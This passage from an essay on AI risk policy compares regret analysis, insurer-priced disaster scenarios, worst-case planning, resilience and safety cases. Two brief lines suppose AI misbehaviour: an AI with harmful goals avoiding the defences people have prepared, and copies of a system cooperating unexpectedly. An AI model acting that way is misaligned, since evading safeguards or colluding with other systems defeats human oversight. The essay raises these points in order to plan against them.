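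They repeat the cycle until they settle on a robust strategy, one that should perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a very wide range of futures.

This invented example has three AI policies and three possible futures. Each number shows how well a policy turns out in a given future, and the number in brackets is its regret, or how much worse it does than the best available policy in that future.

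| Policy | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, and rival developers hold back | AI is dangerous, and rivals go ahead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 10 (0) | −100 (100) | −100 (40) | 100 |
| Release in stages | 8 (2) | −20 (20) | −60 (0) | 20 |
| Ban | 0 (10) | 0 (0) | −90 (30) | 30 |

Releasing in stages has the smallest worst regret. It does badly when AI is dangerous and rivals would have held back, so the analysts return to the first step and add a rule that the government will stop the release if tests find a danger and other countries agree to stop too. Suppose the new policy scores 7, −5 and −60. Its regrets are 3, 5 and 0, so its worst regret is much smaller than that of any original policy. The government has found this policy without estimating how likely any of the futures is.

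But the answer depends heavily on which futures are listed. If the analysts had left out the future in which rivals go ahead, the ban would have had the smallest worst regret of the three original policies, at 10. Someone who is sure that rivals will always go ahead would leave out the middle column, and the ban would lose much of its appeal. Every future on the list has as much influence on the largest regret as any other, however far-fetched it is, and a future left off the list gets a weight of zero.

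Another common summary, the share of futures in which a policy does well, would introduce weights more directly. Suppose an analyst runs a policy through 1,000 futures and reports that it does well in 900. A minister will probably take this to mean that the policy has a 90% chance of success. But the figure depends on how many runs the analyst gave to each kind of future, and another analyst could have produced 400 with the same model. Robust decision making avoids this mistake if analysts report the conditions under which a policy fails instead of the number of failures. In the example, they would say that the ban does badly if rivals go ahead. People can then look for evidence about rivals, which is easier to find than evidence about extinction.

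It is unclear how well the method would work for AI, because it requires a model that connects a policy with its results. Analysts studying a river know a good deal about how water moves, even if they don't know how much rain will fall. With AI, the connection between a licensing rule and human survival is part of what people disagree about. Analysts could treat each side's view as a separate model and test policies against all of them, but the resulting strategy would be robust only across the views they had thought to include. The method therefore handles Knightian uncertainty well but radical uncertainty less well.

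### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, starts from that weakness and proposes a standing procedure for imagining disasters that no one has yet considered. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing unusual risks, then estimate how likely that catastrophe is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also revise their estimates for disasters that have happened. The organisers combine the estimates, publish the story with the result, and commission another story.

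American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme requires them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive material about ten kilometres downwind. The insurers work out what they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

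Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to design a poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. Officials could intervene at each step by watching for suspicious requests to such models, checking laboratories for the relevant materials, or warning passengers.

The Atlanta exercise asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues add the likelihood, so their method brings probabilities back. In their model, the expected yearly loss is

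(frequency of observed disasters × average loss) + (frequency of imagined disasters × average loss)

In an invented example, observed accidents cost $1 billion a year. Underwriters also imagine two scenarios, one with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $200 billion loss and the other with a 0.02% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. These add expected losses of $1 billion and $2 billion a year, for a total of $4 billion. An analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise and notices only a quarter of the imagined risk would put the total at $1.75 billion.

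Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst underestimates the expected loss, but their proof assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. If the underwriters had exaggerated the imagined risk threefold, the true total would be $2 billion and their figure would be $2 billion too high. An analyst who noticed a quarter of that risk's true size would be only $0.75 billion too low. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined catastrophes offer "no reality check", but they allow only for errors that balance out, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor would question.

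Separating the storytellers from the underwriters gives some protection against exaggerated risks. The storytellers' job is to frighten, but sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a probability close to zero. If both groups are anxious, this protection is lost. One exaggerated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban a harmless technology, and this is more likely early on, when there are few other estimates to offset it.

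The underwriters also have to decide whether to price each exact story or the wider class of events it represents. The chance of a bomb at that street corner at that hour is practically zero, but the chance of some radioactive attack on some American city is much higher. Pricing the exact stories will make every risk look tiny, but an underwriter who prices a wider class has to decide how wide it is, which is the reference class problem again. If two stories belong to the same class, the organisers may count the same risk twice.

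Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the writers of these stories may favour disasters that resemble familiar ones, make good drama, or belong to their own field. Several teams with different backgrounds would help, but there would still be some dangers that none of them thought of. An AI system with harmful goals might also avoid whatever people have prepared for, so some stories may have to stay secret, which makes them harder for experts to check.

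The method suits disasters that insurers survive, because an underwriter who charges too little for storm coverage eventually loses money and can correct the estimate. Insurers would never pay claims for human extinction, so an underwriter's estimate of that risk is another expert's judgment, made with the help of a good story. The stories are still useful, because a government can read the one about the subway, notice that nobody is watching the laboratories, and act on that without knowing how likely the attack is.

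### Planning for the worst case

A government could choose a policy without a probability by guarding against the worst outcome it is considering. Carpenter and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that regulators have to account for Knightian uncertainty that will not go away. Under the simplest form of the maxmin rule, they would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. With AI, the worst outcome of going ahead is extinction, so the rule seems to favour stopping.

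But Cowen's post suggests that stopping AI could also lead to extinction, because AI might help us survive other existential risks. Without it, we might die in a pandemic that it would have prevented. Both policies then have the same worst outcome, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Breaking the tie requires judging that one of the stories is too improbable to count. That judgment may be easy, and someone can think that AI is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it without having a number for either. But they are still comparing probabilities, even if they use the rule.

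Carpenter and colleagues warn against the most naive version of the rule, in which a regulator must adopt the strictest possible response whenever an exercise ends with the end of the world. They think any such exercise should include humanity's best attempt to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, any probability above zero makes AI risk everyone's first priority, whatever the evidence, so expected-value reasoning leads to the same policy as planning for the worst case.

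### Resilience

In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. A hospital that can run without its computers for a week will cope better with a flood or a cyberattack, whether or not the attack used AI. A city that can detect a new disease early is better protected whether the disease came from a laboratory or an animal. Such measures have benefits that don't depend on AI, so their break-even probability is often very low or zero.

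Governments would also have to respond quickly to new evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as well. One way is to decide in advance what evidence would change the policy. Carpenter and colleagues discuss "if-then" commitments, an idea from the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky, in which a developer promises to shut down a model if it turns out to have a specified dangerous ability. People with very different risk estimates can agree to the same commitment, since a sceptic doesn't expect the condition to be met and a worried person does. They will still disagree about where to set the condition, because a low threshold could shut down models needlessly if AI is safe, while a high one is dangerous if it isn't.

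Choosing resilience also implicitly gives some disasters more weight than others. Resilience works best against disasters that leave survivors and functioning institutions, so a government that spends its whole budget on recovery is treating recoverable disasters as the ones that matter. A person who expects a single, irreversible loss of control would call that a bet against their view. A government that adopts only measures with other benefits also rejects the independent tests in the table, which cost $500 million and break even at 0.05%. It can defend that choice by appealing to people's freedom, as Narayanan and Kapoor do about restrictions. It can't defend it by saying that its policy is acceptable across the whole range of estimates, because a more ambitious policy would be better for most of that range.

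### Verbal ratings and safety cases

Organisations that don't want to state a probability often use words or scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. Officials can then compare threats without claiming much precision, but they still have to estimate how likely each one is to place it on the grid. If AI extinction could belong in the lowest likelihood category or the highest, officials have to choose one without help from the grid.

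Ratings of what an AI system can do are easier to defend. A developer can test whether a system finds flaws in software and rate that ability as low or high. But an ability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. The same paper criticizes published estimates for AI because they are largely limited to abilities and often leave out who would misuse them, against which targets and by what route. A test score should be the starting point for a risk calculation, but some developers treat it as the result.

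Developers can still set rules based on ratings without a p(doom), for example by requiring extra safeguards for any system rated high, but they have to decide which rating triggers the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would halve the chance of an accident that costs $1 billion. They are worth having if the chance without them is above 2%. A developer that requires them only for systems rated high is in effect claiming that those systems exceed 2% and lower-rated systems don't, unless it chose the threshold for some other reason, such as public opinion. The threshold is easier to check than a p(doom), because some systems near it may cause small accidents that people can count.

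A safety case goes further, since the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This shifts the burden of proof to the company from critics, who would otherwise have to show that the system is dangerous. Someone who agrees with Price about burdens of proof will like this, but someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor may ask what gives the state the right to require a safety case.

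According to the same paper, safety cases can't replace risk estimates, because they aren't meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm would be or to cover every way things could go wrong. A company could write a strong argument that its system won't help anyone build a weapon, yet never mention that thousands of copies of it might cooperate unexpectedly. A regulator who accepts the argument treats the missing scenario as if it had no weight. The paper recommends building broad models of risk first and using them as evidence in the safety case.

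Its survey of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines found that all five require guarantees that specified events will not happen and limit the estimated probability of everything else. The guarantees might appeal to people who refuse to state a probability, because an engineer who can prove that a reactor will shut down when it overheats doesn't have to estimate how often the shutdown will fail. But somebody still has to decide which events need a guarantee.

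Guarantees are also much harder to give for AI. Engineers design a reactor part by part and know what each part does. Developers make today's AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well on data, and they can't tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. The paper therefore calls for research into systems whose behaviour developers can prove. Until then, a company that promises its model will never do something is expressing its confidence in words, and a regulator has to decide how far to trust it.
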